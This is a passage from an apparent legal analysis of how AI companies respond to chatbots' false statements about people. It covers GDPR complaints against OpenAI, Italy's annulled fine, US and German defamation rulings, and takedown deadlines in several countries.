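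Even then, her claim would depend on where the false conviction came from. If the model memorised a blog post, its weights would contain false data to correct. If it confused her with the accountant, the weights may hold only accurate data about both women. If it invented the conviction, the weights may not contain it at all. The EDPB accepts that a model may output inaccurate personal data that it has inferred statistically, but the EDPB's test for anonymity concerns people whose data were used in training. Private people are particularly at risk from invented claims, and their right to a correction in the weights is the least certain.

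### Three complaints and no decision

Three people have complained to European regulators about this problem in ChatGPT. Their cases show what OpenAI offered when they invoked the GDPR.

The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik asked ChatGPT for his biography. It gave a wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with several articles he had not written. On 27 March 2023 he emailed OpenAI to ask what data it held about him and to have the title and date corrected. According to *Complaint against unlawful processing of personal data* (Gawronski, 2023), OpenAI first replied that it had dealt with the request by blocking ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. On 18 April it wrote that it was "unable to change the information" but offered to stop ChatGPT from generating his name, which its first reply had described as already done.

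If a researcher wants a chatbot to give the correct title of a paper, blocking it from mentioning him does little to help. In *AI, LLMs, GDPR complaint, and human dignity*, Olejnik calls the attempt to comply by blocking "an obvious misunderstanding". OpenAI took 22 days to tell him that it would not correct the text, so its reply met the one-month deadline.

His lawyer, Maciej Gawronski, complained to the Polish regulator on 29 August 2023. Besides the rights to access and rectification, the complaint relies on Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into their systems from the start. The Article 25 claim is potentially the most far-reaching. If the regulator accepts it, a company breaks the law as soon as it releases a model it cannot correct, and technical difficulty becomes much less of an excuse. The regulator began investigating in September 2023 but had not decided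 by March 2025 (TechCrunch, 2025), and no decision is known to have followed.

Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who founded noyb, had a simpler complaint, that ChatGPT kept getting his date of birth wrong. noyb filed the case in Austria on 29 April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure, and Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. Birthdays are the kind of fact that Kalai and colleagues expect models to get wrong. A date of birth is also a clear test of Article 16 because it has one undisputed answer.

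According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for Schrems and said that correction was impossible. It could filter or block data on certain prompts, such as his name, but only by blocking all information about him. OpenAI had offered Olejnik a block as the solution, but now described the same block as too broad for Schrems. Perhaps it had become more careful about hiding information about public figures, or different staff gave different answers. A filter that caught only dates of birth next to his name seems possible in principle, but it would still leave ChatGPT without the right date.

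The Austrian regulator tried conciliation in May 2024. In June OpenAI answered Schrems's request for access to his data, but noyb considered the answer incomplete. The case then fell under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, which makes a company answer mainly to the regulator in the country of its main EU office. OpenAI's main EU office is in Dublin, and by January 2025 the complaint had reached the Irish Data Protection Commission. In December 2025, noyb's running log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2024), still listed it as pending.

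Arve Hjalmar Holmen's position is closer to Marsh's, since Holmen has no public role or criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence. It set the story in Trondheim, his home town, and got the number and sex of his children right. These correct details suggest that the model had learned something about him, although three sons and a large Norwegian city could have been guessed. He complained to OpenAI and received a template answer.

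ChatGPT no longer produced the false story about Holmen by the time noyb filed his complaint with the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025. OpenAI had added web search, and the chatbot now looked people up when users asked who they were. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the false data may still be in the model and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to users. noyb is right about the law, but this helps Holmen only if the model's weights contain the false story or other false information about him.

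Of the three complaints, only Holmen's explicitly seeks a change to the model's weights. noyb wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and to "fine-tune" the model until it produces accurate results about him. A ruling on that request would show whether regulators think Article 58 lets them order such a change. OpenAI might find the order hard to carry out, because further training can make the model less likely to repeat the murder story without fully preventing it.

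noyb had tried to keep the case in Norway. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office, where it found 22 employees on LinkedIn, mostly in sales and customer roles, had no real say over the model. By the end of June 2025 the Irish regulator was leading the case all the same. The case page that noyb (2025) keeps still listed it as pending on 24 November 2026, twenty months after the complaint.

These delays mean that a company that replies on time and blocks a name runs little risk until a regulator rules. OpenAI had to answer Olejnik within a month, but more than three years later no regulator is known to have decided whether a block was an adequate answer. This may not be why OpenAI chose blocks. It told both Olejnik and Schrems that it could not correct the information, and if that was true, a quicker regulator could not have obtained a correction either.

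### Italy's ban and its annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, moved much faster. ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023, and ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT went offline there. On 11 April the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban. One was that OpenAI provide a tool people could use to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible.

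ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had created a way to request the erasure of inaccurate information, but it told the Garante that correcting it was technically impossible for the time being.

The Garante's case against OpenAI is the clearest example in European data protection of a deadline that favoured changes outside the weights. The Garante allowed less than three weeks for most of its conditions and accepted deletion as a fallback. OpenAI could not have retrained a model in that time, and it responded with a request form. It might well have chosen a form anyway, since it had offered Olejnik a block under the ordinary one-month rule. The fallback became normal practice. According to a passage from the regulators' 2024 taskforce report, quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, OpenAI suggests erasure when ChatGPT's technical complexity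 makes rectification unfeasible.

The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a fine of €15 million. Tribunale di Roma (2026), the judgment on OpenAI's appeal, lists the reasons for the fine. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the data breach, had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training its models, had an inadequate privacy policy, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in 2023. Inaccurate answers are not among these reasons, but they may have been among the infringements that the Garante considered ongoing and had sent to the Irish regulator.

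The Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provided a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled it on 18 March 2026 because of the one-stop-shop rule. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin company as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were under way, so the whole case belonged in Ireland from then on. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law in other respects. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final decision of its kind in Europe.

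### Proposed EU changes and the Californian rules

These duties may change slightly. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital rules, including the GDPR (Jones Day, *EU Digital Omnibus*, 2025). It would leave the rights to rectification, erasure and restriction and the one-month reply period unchanged, but two of its amendments are relevant to where companies correct their systems.

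One proposed change would narrow the definition of personal data. Information would count as personal for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. Someone who only stores a model's weights might find it easier to argue that the weights contain no personal data. The change would help a chatbot company much less when its product prints Marsh's full name next to an accusation.

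The other amendment concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions. A company that found such data in its training text or its model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and prevent its disclosure in other ways. The GDPR would then explicitly allow an output-layer correction in place of a model-level one. The amendment would not cover Marsh or Holmen, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article. But companies could cite it as a sign of what lawmakers consider reasonable.

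Neither amendment was law in May 2026, when the EU's institutions agreed on another part of the package, covering the AI Act. Parliament was still working on the data protection part, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The Council of the EU, which represents member governments, had circulated its own redraft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), in February, so the final wording may differ from the Commission's.

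The California Consumer Privacy Act gives California residents similar rights. A business has 45 days to act on a request to correct or delete personal information and can extend this by another 45. It must make commercially reasonable efforts to correct inaccurate information, a standard similar to the GDPR's "every reasonable step". The right to deletion is narrower than in Europe because it covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request. If Marsh lived in California, she could not use this right to remove a conviction that the model had learned from a blog or made up.

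California has moved away from Hamburg's position on the status of model weights. Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that the Hamburg paper had intensified an international debate. A month later, California amended its law, effective January 2025, to make clear that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. A company can no longer answer a Californian's request by saying that a model is only numbers, but the amendment does not settle whether the company must change the model's weights or may filter its outputs.

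## How do defamation rulings reward or punish quick suppression?

Courts in the United States and Germany have begun to rule on chatbots' false statements in defamation cases, though no data protection regulator is known to have decided a complaint about one. American courts usually ask whether the company was at fault, so its response to a complaint can matter a great deal. German courts can order a company to stop making a statement without finding fault, and can penalise it if the statement reappears.

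### Fault and notice in American law

In most American states, Ellen Marsh would have to prove that the company communicated a false and damaging statement about her to someone else, that it was at fault, and that she is entitled to damages. Lawyers call this communication "publication", even if only one parent read the answer.

A private person such as Marsh usually has to show negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care. A public figure must prove actual malice, a legal term meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for the publication, not just the company in general, had this state of mind.

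The Supreme Court created the actual malice standard for newspapers in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that the paper's failure to retract when Sullivan asked was not adequate proof of actual malice. The paper had already printed the statement by then. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, so a complaint on Monday changes what the company knows when the chatbot answers on Tuesday.

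Notice can also affect damages. In a Georgia case, OpenAI argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) that the state's retraction statute barred punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant, because the plaintiff had never asked for a correction. Statutes like this give publishers a reason to correct quickly. It is unclear whether a filter would count as a retraction, since it does not tell people who have already read the accusation that it was wrong.

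### Walters v. OpenAI: no complaint before the lawsuit

The Georgia plaintiff was Mark Walters, the radio host whose name ChatGPT never blocked. On 3 May 2023 his friend Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. When Riehl pasted in passages from the lawsuit, ChatGPT summarised them correctly. He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open web pages, but later produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money.

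Riehl had the real lawsuit in front of him and knew that the summary was wrong. He and Walters later tried to reproduce the error, and OpenAI told the court there was no evidence that ChatGPT had ever repeated it. Walters admitted that the error had not harmed him, and he had not told OpenAI about it before he sued.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) lists three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had proved neither negligence nor actual malice, and he had shown no recoverable damages.

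On negligence, OpenAI benefited from work it had done before anyone complained. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the judge found that OpenAI had taken reasonable care to "reduce the likelihood of hallucination". OpenAI's expert had pointed to the company's training of its models on huge amounts of text and then on human feedback, both of which shape a model's weights. AEI argues that the ruling encourages other AI companies to make similar efforts. If so, American negligence law gives companies some reason to improve their models in general, but not to correct what a model produces about one person.

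Law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads Judge Cason as implying that taking steps to reduce hallucination rules out actual malice. That would be very generous to a company that took general precautions and then ignored a specific complaint. But Walters had not complained, and Cason stressed that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false.

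OpenAI's expert also wrote that a developer cannot feasibly check the accuracy of answers as a model produces them, and that any attempt to mediate them in real time would undercut the technology's main benefits. OpenAI filed this on 14 November 2024, twelve days before a Reddit post drew attention to ChatGPT's name filter. The filter doesn't check accuracy, so it doesn't affect the first claim, but the second is harder to reconcile with a product that already cut off some of its replies. A plaintiff who had complained first could cite the filter as a measure OpenAI was able to take.

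### Starbuck v. Google: new accusations after notice

Robby Starbuck did complain first. He later dropped his case against Meta, according to Claims Journal, but he is still suing Google. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) accuses Google of spreading lies about him through its AI products for nearly two years. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026).

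At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true. In Delaware, where Starbuck sued, the plaintiff need only show that success is possible, not probable. The following events are therefore allegations.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. He complained on X, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. In February 2024 the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Google's legal department received written complaints from Starbuck on or around 31 July and 12 August 2025. He is suing over 22 outputs, the earliest from 14 August, about two days after the second complaint arrived.

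Google's systems repeated some accusations, placing Starbuck at the Capitol riot four times between 15 and 27 August. Many news articles about his suit against Meta had mentioned him alongside the riot, which may have made this error more likely. Other accusations kept changing. The claim on 14 August was that at least eight women had accused him of sexual misconduct, and on 9 September it was that the accusers were women in the music industry. By October the claims were that he had a 2001 assault conviction and had shot a man in the leg. A filter matching the wording of one accusation would have missed the next.

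Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams distinguished it because Cason had ruled after both sides had exchanged evidence and because Walters had never warned OpenAI. Starbuck says he warned Google before it generated any of the 22 outputs. Google objected that he had not revealed what his written complaints said. Adams answered that the complaints might have listed the same accusations, and that the people responsible for Google's outputs might have received them and done nothing, though they could have acted. Starbuck may be unable to prove any of this. But under Adams's reasoning, notice could establish actual malice against an AI company, and a company that acted quickly is in a better position than one that did nothing.

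Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding case that required Starbuck to do this so early in the suit. If the suit continues, Starbuck's lawyers can ask Google what corrections it tried and what others it considered. AI companies have rarely disclosed this information.

Google said publicly that the claims mostly concerned Bard errors it had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The 22 outputs date from 2025, after Google had merged Bard into Gemini. Judge Adams still considered the old complaints. She reasoned that the two products might share the same design, so the Bard complaints could count as some evidence about Gemini. If other judges agree, a complaint that led a company to block an accusation in one product may be used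 against the company when a later product repeats the accusation.

The ruling is weaker on the AI's alleged admissions. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to being deliberately biased against him and to having given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. Adams accepted both as possible because nobody had yet produced evidence about what the system can know. But a language model can make up a figure about its own users as easily as it makes up a criminal conviction. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), an American legal blog, calls such admissions "red herrings". It takes the notice argument more seriously, and suggests that continuing to publish after Google's executives and lawyers knew of the falsehoods might be enough to show actual malice, provided the outputs reached people who might have been deceived and not just people investigating the errors.

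A plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can still lose. Walters also survived one, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, but lost after the court considered the evidence.

### Keene v. Google: seventeen months of changing claims

James Keene's defamation suit against Google in Illinois concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and Apple TV dramatised his story in *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the amended complaint he filed on 14 October 2026 alleges that he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

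The alleged statements include the following.

| Date | Alleged content |
|---|---|
| 24–30 May 2025 | Keene is serving a life sentence, later described as being for the murders of three women |
| 15 June 2026 | Keene is serving a life sentence without parole in Butner, North Carolina |
| 8 July 2026 | Keene was a "successful drug/gun dealer" |
| 27 September 2026 | Keene was a "former drug-dealing kingpin" |
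| 28 September 2026 | Keene received ten years in prison in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy |

*Black Bird* is about Keene's attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison, so Google's system may have merged the two men. If so, the error resembles the one about Marsh and the accountant, and blocking the word "murder" would not fix it. The claim about a life sentence allegedly reappeared a year after Keene's first complaints, this time without any mention of the three women.

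The latest statements are also less clearly false than the first. Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was never a kingpin. Those are narrower disputes than whether he murdered three women. Google may have corrected the worst error and left smaller ones, or the summaries may vary from one search to the next.

In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin allowed part of the case to proceed. The court treats Keene as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure for purposes of this dispute, so he has to prove actual malice. He argues that Google's failure to correct the statements over seventeen months shows it. Google had argued that its disclaimers made clear the summaries were not statements of fact. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports the same argument from a brief filed that January in what appears to be this case. Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether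 a disclaimer had even appeared. A disclaimer is the easiest output-layer measure to add, since it changes nothing in the answer. One helped OpenAI against Walters, but neither Starbuck's nor Keene's judge has accepted a disclaimer as a reason to end a case early.

### Court orders against future statements

Keene is asking for money, but an American plaintiff who wants a court to forbid a statement faces a further obstacle, because the First Amendment makes judges reluctant to ban speech in advance. In defamation cases, they almost never do so before trial, and states differ on what they may do afterward. In *Balboa Island Village Inn v. Lemen* (2007), California's Supreme Court allowed an order against repeating statements that a court had found defamatory. In *Kinney v. Barnes* (2014), the Texas Supreme Court allowed orders to delete such statements but not orders against repeating them.

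The Texas court was cautious partly because a speaker can get around a ban on exact words by choosing others, while a ban on anything similar may also cover lawful speech. This concern applies directly to chatbots. A human defendant can at least decide to stop making the accusation, but a chatbot company may not know how to stop its model from rewording it without also blocking accurate answers. American courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects chatbot output, so they may eventually treat orders against chatbot companies differently.

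The limits on injunctions in the United States make the risk of damages more important. If a company pays Marsh but leaves its chatbot unchanged, the next false answer can lead to another claim, and she can cite the first case to show that the company had notice.

### Could a company's fix be used against it?

A company might hesitate to fix a problem after a complaint if the fix would look like an admission of fault. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff cannot use a measure taken after the harm to prove negligence, other culpable conduct or a defect, and most states have similar rules. If the company blocks Marsh's name on 5 March, she generally cannot use the block to prove that the company was careless on 1 March.

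The protection has two gaps. First, a plaintiff can use the later fix for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the company denies that it was. If a company tells the court that nobody could have stopped the false answer, Marsh can reply that the company stopped it four days later.

Second, the rule only protects fixes made after the harm. Suppose the accusation returns in new words on 1 April. The block of 5 March predates that harm, so a jury can hear about it. The company can argue that the block proves it took the complaint seriously, while Marsh can argue that the company knew of the accusation and chose a filter that any engineer could have expected to miss a paraphrase. How convincing either argument is may depend on whether the company tested the filter with other wordings. There is very little case law on this for AI systems.

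### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

What the company knew matters less under German law. A person or business whose reputation suffers from an unlawful statement can demand, without proving fault, that whoever is responsible stop making it. Courts can order this quickly through a preliminary injunction.

LG München I (2026), a Munich regional court judgment of 28 May, is an example involving a generated answer. The claimants were a publisher and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. A second search on 26 January also returned a "yes", with different details. Together, the summaries accused the claimants of luring customers into subscription traps,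 charging for services based on phone calls that never took place, and changing names to avoid identification.

The summaries also falsely linked the claimants to other companies. One of the cited sources was a law firm's warning about another company, which did not mention the claimants. As with Marsh and the accountant, the source may have been accurate about the company it described.

The claimants' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. On 10 February they searched again and, by their account, got a summary that was similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

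Sometime after that first letter, new summaries began warning users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. The warning was better than a block because it corrected the confusion. Google told the court that the old text was no longer available because of a revision "through machine learning", and argued that the claimants no longer needed an injunction. It did not explain whether the revision changed the model's weights, the pages the system retrieved or something else.

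LG München I disagreed. It accepted in paragraph 83 of its judgment that the original summaries were not currently appearing. But Google had not signed an undertaking to stop, backed by a contractual penalty, which is the usual way to end such a dispute in Germany. The court also could not safely rule out that Google's algorithms would display the statements again. It therefore found that the risk of repetition remained and granted the claimants an injunction.

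This is the clearest judicial statement so far that a complaint about a generative system isn't settled just because the system now gives a better answer. Google could not promise that its product wouldn't repeat the original claim, whereas a newspaper can decide not to repeat a claim it has corrected.

Google also argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information, and so had to act only once it knew of an obvious violation. The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements, because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Google therefore could not use the protections that EU law gives to services hosting other people's content. The court left open whether Google had to check a summary only after a complaint, because the claimants had complained both by email and through the form. It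 said Google could have compared the summary with its sources but had not done so even after those complaints.

The court refused to forbid the allegation that the claimants sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because neither summary contained it and readers could only have inferred it. The injunction applies to the statements as they appeared in the two summaries.

### Why a €250,000 penalty favours a dependable block

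For each breach of the injunction, Google faces a penalty of up to €250,000, or detention of its managers if the court cannot collect the money. The court can also order detention directly, for up to six months at a time and two years in total. These are maximums, and the penalty for a first breach would probably be far lower. German courts impose these penalties only if the company was at fault. Carelessness counts as fault, but a company that had done everything it reasonably could would have a defence.

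The injunction lets Google choose how to comply. Unlike *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, this dispute was not about what a model's weights contain. Google can change the weights, exclude the misleading source or show no AI Overview for searches about the publisher. The last option is fast and easy to test, and users lose little because they still get ordinary search results.

Further training is riskier because it lowers the probability of a false answer without bringing it to zero. Suppose Google trained its model until only one summary in 10,000 repeated the accusation. If people ran 10,000 such searches and each answer were independent, the chance of at least one repetition would be

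1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63 percent.

An engineer might be pleased with an error rate that low, but a lawyer who had to promise a court that the statement would not return would probably still ask for a block. The same reasoning applies to the undertaking that Google declined to sign, because a company can safely make such a promise only if it trusts the mechanism that enforces it.

A block has to cover paraphrases to be dependable. German courts generally read an injunction as covering statements with the same core content in different words. It is untested how they would apply this to summaries that a system rewrites for every search. The Munich order lists the accusations in general terms but refers to particular summaries, so the two sides could dispute whether it covers reworded ones. The cautious course for Google is to block more than the order requires, which is another reason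 to suppress summaries about the publisher entirely.

*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (Foo, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google had announced it would appeal. No decision on the appeal is known.

### The Hamburg and Berlin decisions

A Hamburg court had already held Elon Musk's company xAI responsible for the words of its chatbot, Grok, which replies to users on the social network X from its own account. On 6 August 2025, Grok posted that a large share of the funding of Campact, a German campaign group, came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money.

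In an order of 23 September, LG Hamburg (2025) forbade the statement under the same scale of penalties as in Munich. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* identifies the defendant as xAI. The company had a chance to respond in court but offered nothing to show that the claim was true. The judges held that the account's operator had adopted the statements by presenting them there, and that it made no difference that an AI had written them. They added that users would give Grok's posts particular weight because Grok described its statements as based on facts. It is unclear whether xAI challenged the order, and no later ruling is known.

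The court issued its order 48 days after the post, which is less time than many large models take to train. Campact's problem was also simpler than the Munich publisher's. The post was still online when the court ruled, and xAI could remove it by deleting a single page. But the order also forbids xAI to make the statement again, and deleting the post does not stop Grok from generating the statement in another conversation.

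A Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court held that users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites and that the search engine only provides the technical framework. It declined to treat the summaries as the operator's own commercial communication.

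The Berlin ruling conflicts less with Munich than it appears to, because the Berlin claimants relied on trademark and unfair competition law, so the court did not decide who answers for a false accusation. Someone can reasonably think that Google isn't advertising when its AI mentions a brand but is responsible when its AI falsely accuses someone of fraud. The Berlin court's view of what users understand could still help Google in its Munich appeal, because a summary is harder to call Google's own statement if readers take it to be other people's information.

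Grünecker, a German law firm, prefers the Berlin approach and warns that making providers liable for every output could lead to "overly restrictive content moderation". The €250,000 penalty makes this warning more plausible, since a company loses little by suppressing too much. But Grünecker also thinks the most consequential part of the Munich ruling may be the duty to check a disputed summary against its sources after a complaint. That duty could produce more careful corrections. Anyone comparing the Munich summary with the law firm's article would have found that the system had mixed up two companies, which they could not have learned from a list of forbidden words.

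### When the accusation returns in other words

Suppose Marsh complains and the company blocks every reply containing both "Ellen Marsh" and "fraud". Two months later, the chatbot tells another parent that Marsh went to prison for stealing from her school.

In the United States, the filter would help the company most if Marsh were a public figure. Its staff could testify that they had acted at once and believed the problem solved, which is hard to reconcile with reckless disregard for the truth. That testimony would be harder to give after a second complaint. According to Starbuck, the false claims were continuing when Meta's lawyer told him the company had done enough. A company that closes a complaint without checking whether its fix works gives the next plaintiff useful evidence.

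As a private person, Marsh would only have to show that the filter fell short of reasonable care. She could argue that language models are well known for rephrasing things, and that the company should have tried a few obvious paraphrases before relying on two keywords. The reasonable-care standard is probably the American rule that best exposes a superficial fix. No American court is known to have applied it to an AI company that ignored or mishandled a private person's complaint.

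In Germany, the company's good intentions would not prevent an injunction. If Marsh already had one, she could return to the same court with a screenshot and ask for a penalty, and the parties would argue about whether a claim that she went to prison for theft has the same core as a claim that she was convicted of fraud. If she had none, the new answer would show a real risk of repetition. The company might improve its model, but no German court has yet required that in a case about a false statement, and blocking every reply that contains her name would be quicker.

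Such a block carries almost no risk under either country's defamation law. A company can be liable for a false statement about Marsh, but a chatbot's refusal to mention her gives her no defamation claim. Hood was in the same position when ChatGPT stopped writing his name.

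## What do takedown deadlines require of companies that generate content?

Takedown laws set much shorter deadlines than data protection law, as short as two hours in India. But lawmakers wrote these laws for stored items with an address, such as a post, video or search result. A chatbot or image generator makes a new item whenever a user asks for one, and most takedown duties do not cover items that do not exist yet.

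### Laws that depend on an address

The usual template for takedown rules is section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law. It protects services that store users' material or link to it from paying damages when the material infringes copyright. To keep this protection, a host must remove material "expeditiously" after a valid notice, which must identify the material and help the host find it. If the user objects, the host normally puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Section 512 doesn't set a number of hours for removal, and a host that ignores a notice only loses its protection.

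The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) takes a similar approach to every kind of illegal content, including defamation. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for content it stores for users if it does not know that the content is illegal, or removes it expeditiously once it does. Article 16 requires hosts to accept notices, which should give the exact location of the content. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful host could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal.

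If a parent publishes the chatbot's false answer about Ellen Marsh on a shared page, the company probably isn't hosting a user's content, because its own system wrote the text. The Munich court refused Google host protection for that reason. Without host protection, removing the page promptly can limit the harm but doesn't by itself free the company from liability.

A court order can cover more than a takedown notice. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice allowed national courts to order hosts to remove posts equivalent to one already found unlawful, as long as the host does not have to make a new assessment of each post. Facebook could comply by searching its stored posts for close variants, but a chatbot company would have to recognise variants as its model produced them, which in practice means running a filter.

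### Deadlines of 48, three and two hours

Some newer laws set the deadline in hours. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives American platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image published without the consent of the person it shows, even if it is AI-generated. The Act covers public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content, and sites that regularly publish such images. The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, which must include a signature, contact details, a good-faith statement that the image is non-consensual, and enough information to locate it.

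Unlike the DMCA, the Act gives users no procedure for objecting to a removal. It also protects platforms from claims over images they remove in good faith, even if the images turn out to be lawful. Platforms therefore have a strong incentive to remove an image when they are in doubt.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026. Platforms face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation at the 2025 rate. The week before enforcement began, the FTC's chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, but not OpenAI or xAI (FTC, 2026). Some of the 15 also make image generators, but the selection suggests that the agency was thinking mainly of platforms where people post pictures.

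The UK's 48-hour rule is now law under section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June. It requires search engines and services where users can encounter each other's content to run proportionate systems designed to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report from the person in it or someone acting for them. Because the duty is to run such systems, one late removal is not automatically a breach. A provider can decline a report if it considers that the content is not an intimate image or that the report came from somebody else.

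According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), ministers can add detail about what a valid report must contain but cannot use that power to change the 48-hour deadline. Ofcom, the online safety regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) reports that disobeying a final Ofcom decision about intimate images is now also a crime.

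India's deadlines are shorter still. Under rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, platforms have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after a court or government notification, and two hours to remove non-consensual intimate images (*India Slashes Social Media Takedown Window to Three Hours*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, writes that a complaint starts the two-hour clock and that a platform can lose its legal protection for users' content if it does not comply. Singh calls the changes proposals, but Hindustan Times' *Govt reduces 'unlawful' content removal deadline for social media firms* (2026) reported them as adopted in the same week, and law firms date their official publication to 10 February.

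The three-hour rule applies to content that is illegal under any Indian law, according to the German broadcaster DW. It could therefore cover a post that repeats a chatbot's false accusation, if a court or the government orders the post removed.

| Law | Who must act | What starts the clock | Time | Does generating the content again breach the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMCA, s. 512 | Hosts and search services that want protection from copyright damages | A notice that identifies the material, or other knowledge | Expeditiously | No; a new item needs a new notice |
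| DSA, Arts. 6 and 16 | Hosts of users' content | A sufficiently clear notice, or other knowledge | Expeditiously | No, unless a court order covers equivalent content |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Public forums for users' content; sites that regularly publish such images | A valid request from the person shown or a representative | 48 hours | No; only known identical copies count |
| UK, s. 100 | Services where users share content; search engines | A report from the person shown or a representative | 48 hours | Only if the new item is on the service and the provider identifies it as substantially the same |
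| India, 2026 rules | Platforms and other intermediaries | A court or government notification; for intimate images, a complaint | Three hours; two hours | Not under the removal deadline alone |

Unlike China's rules on generated content, none of these removal duties requires a company to change its model.

The best evidence so far on the effects of very short deadlines comes from India. Singh warned that even a 24-hour deadline leaves little time for thorough human review, so platforms may rely more on automated systems. Sinha (2026) reports in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* that the automated takedown mandate has led to a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms. On 25 November, an official of the Indian National Congress party's youth wing asked the Delhi High Court to strike down a central part of the mandate, naming Meta and two ministries as respondents.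 The party complains that Meta's systems suppress lawful political speech. Part of the surge could come from the government sending more orders, and these cases concern posts, not chatbots. Still, they suggest that a platform with three hours to comply will turn to automation first.

The government's power to issue these orders is also in dispute. In August, Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026) reported that India's Supreme Court had paused challenges in two high courts to Sahyog, the government's takedown portal. The government had asked to move the cases to the Supreme Court.

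### One picture and 48 hours

Suppose a user of an American social network uploads Marsh's staff photo to the network's own image generator, asks for a nude picture of her and posts the result. If Marsh sends a valid removal request at 9 a.m. on Monday, the network has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to remove the post. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, such as a repost of the same file by another user.

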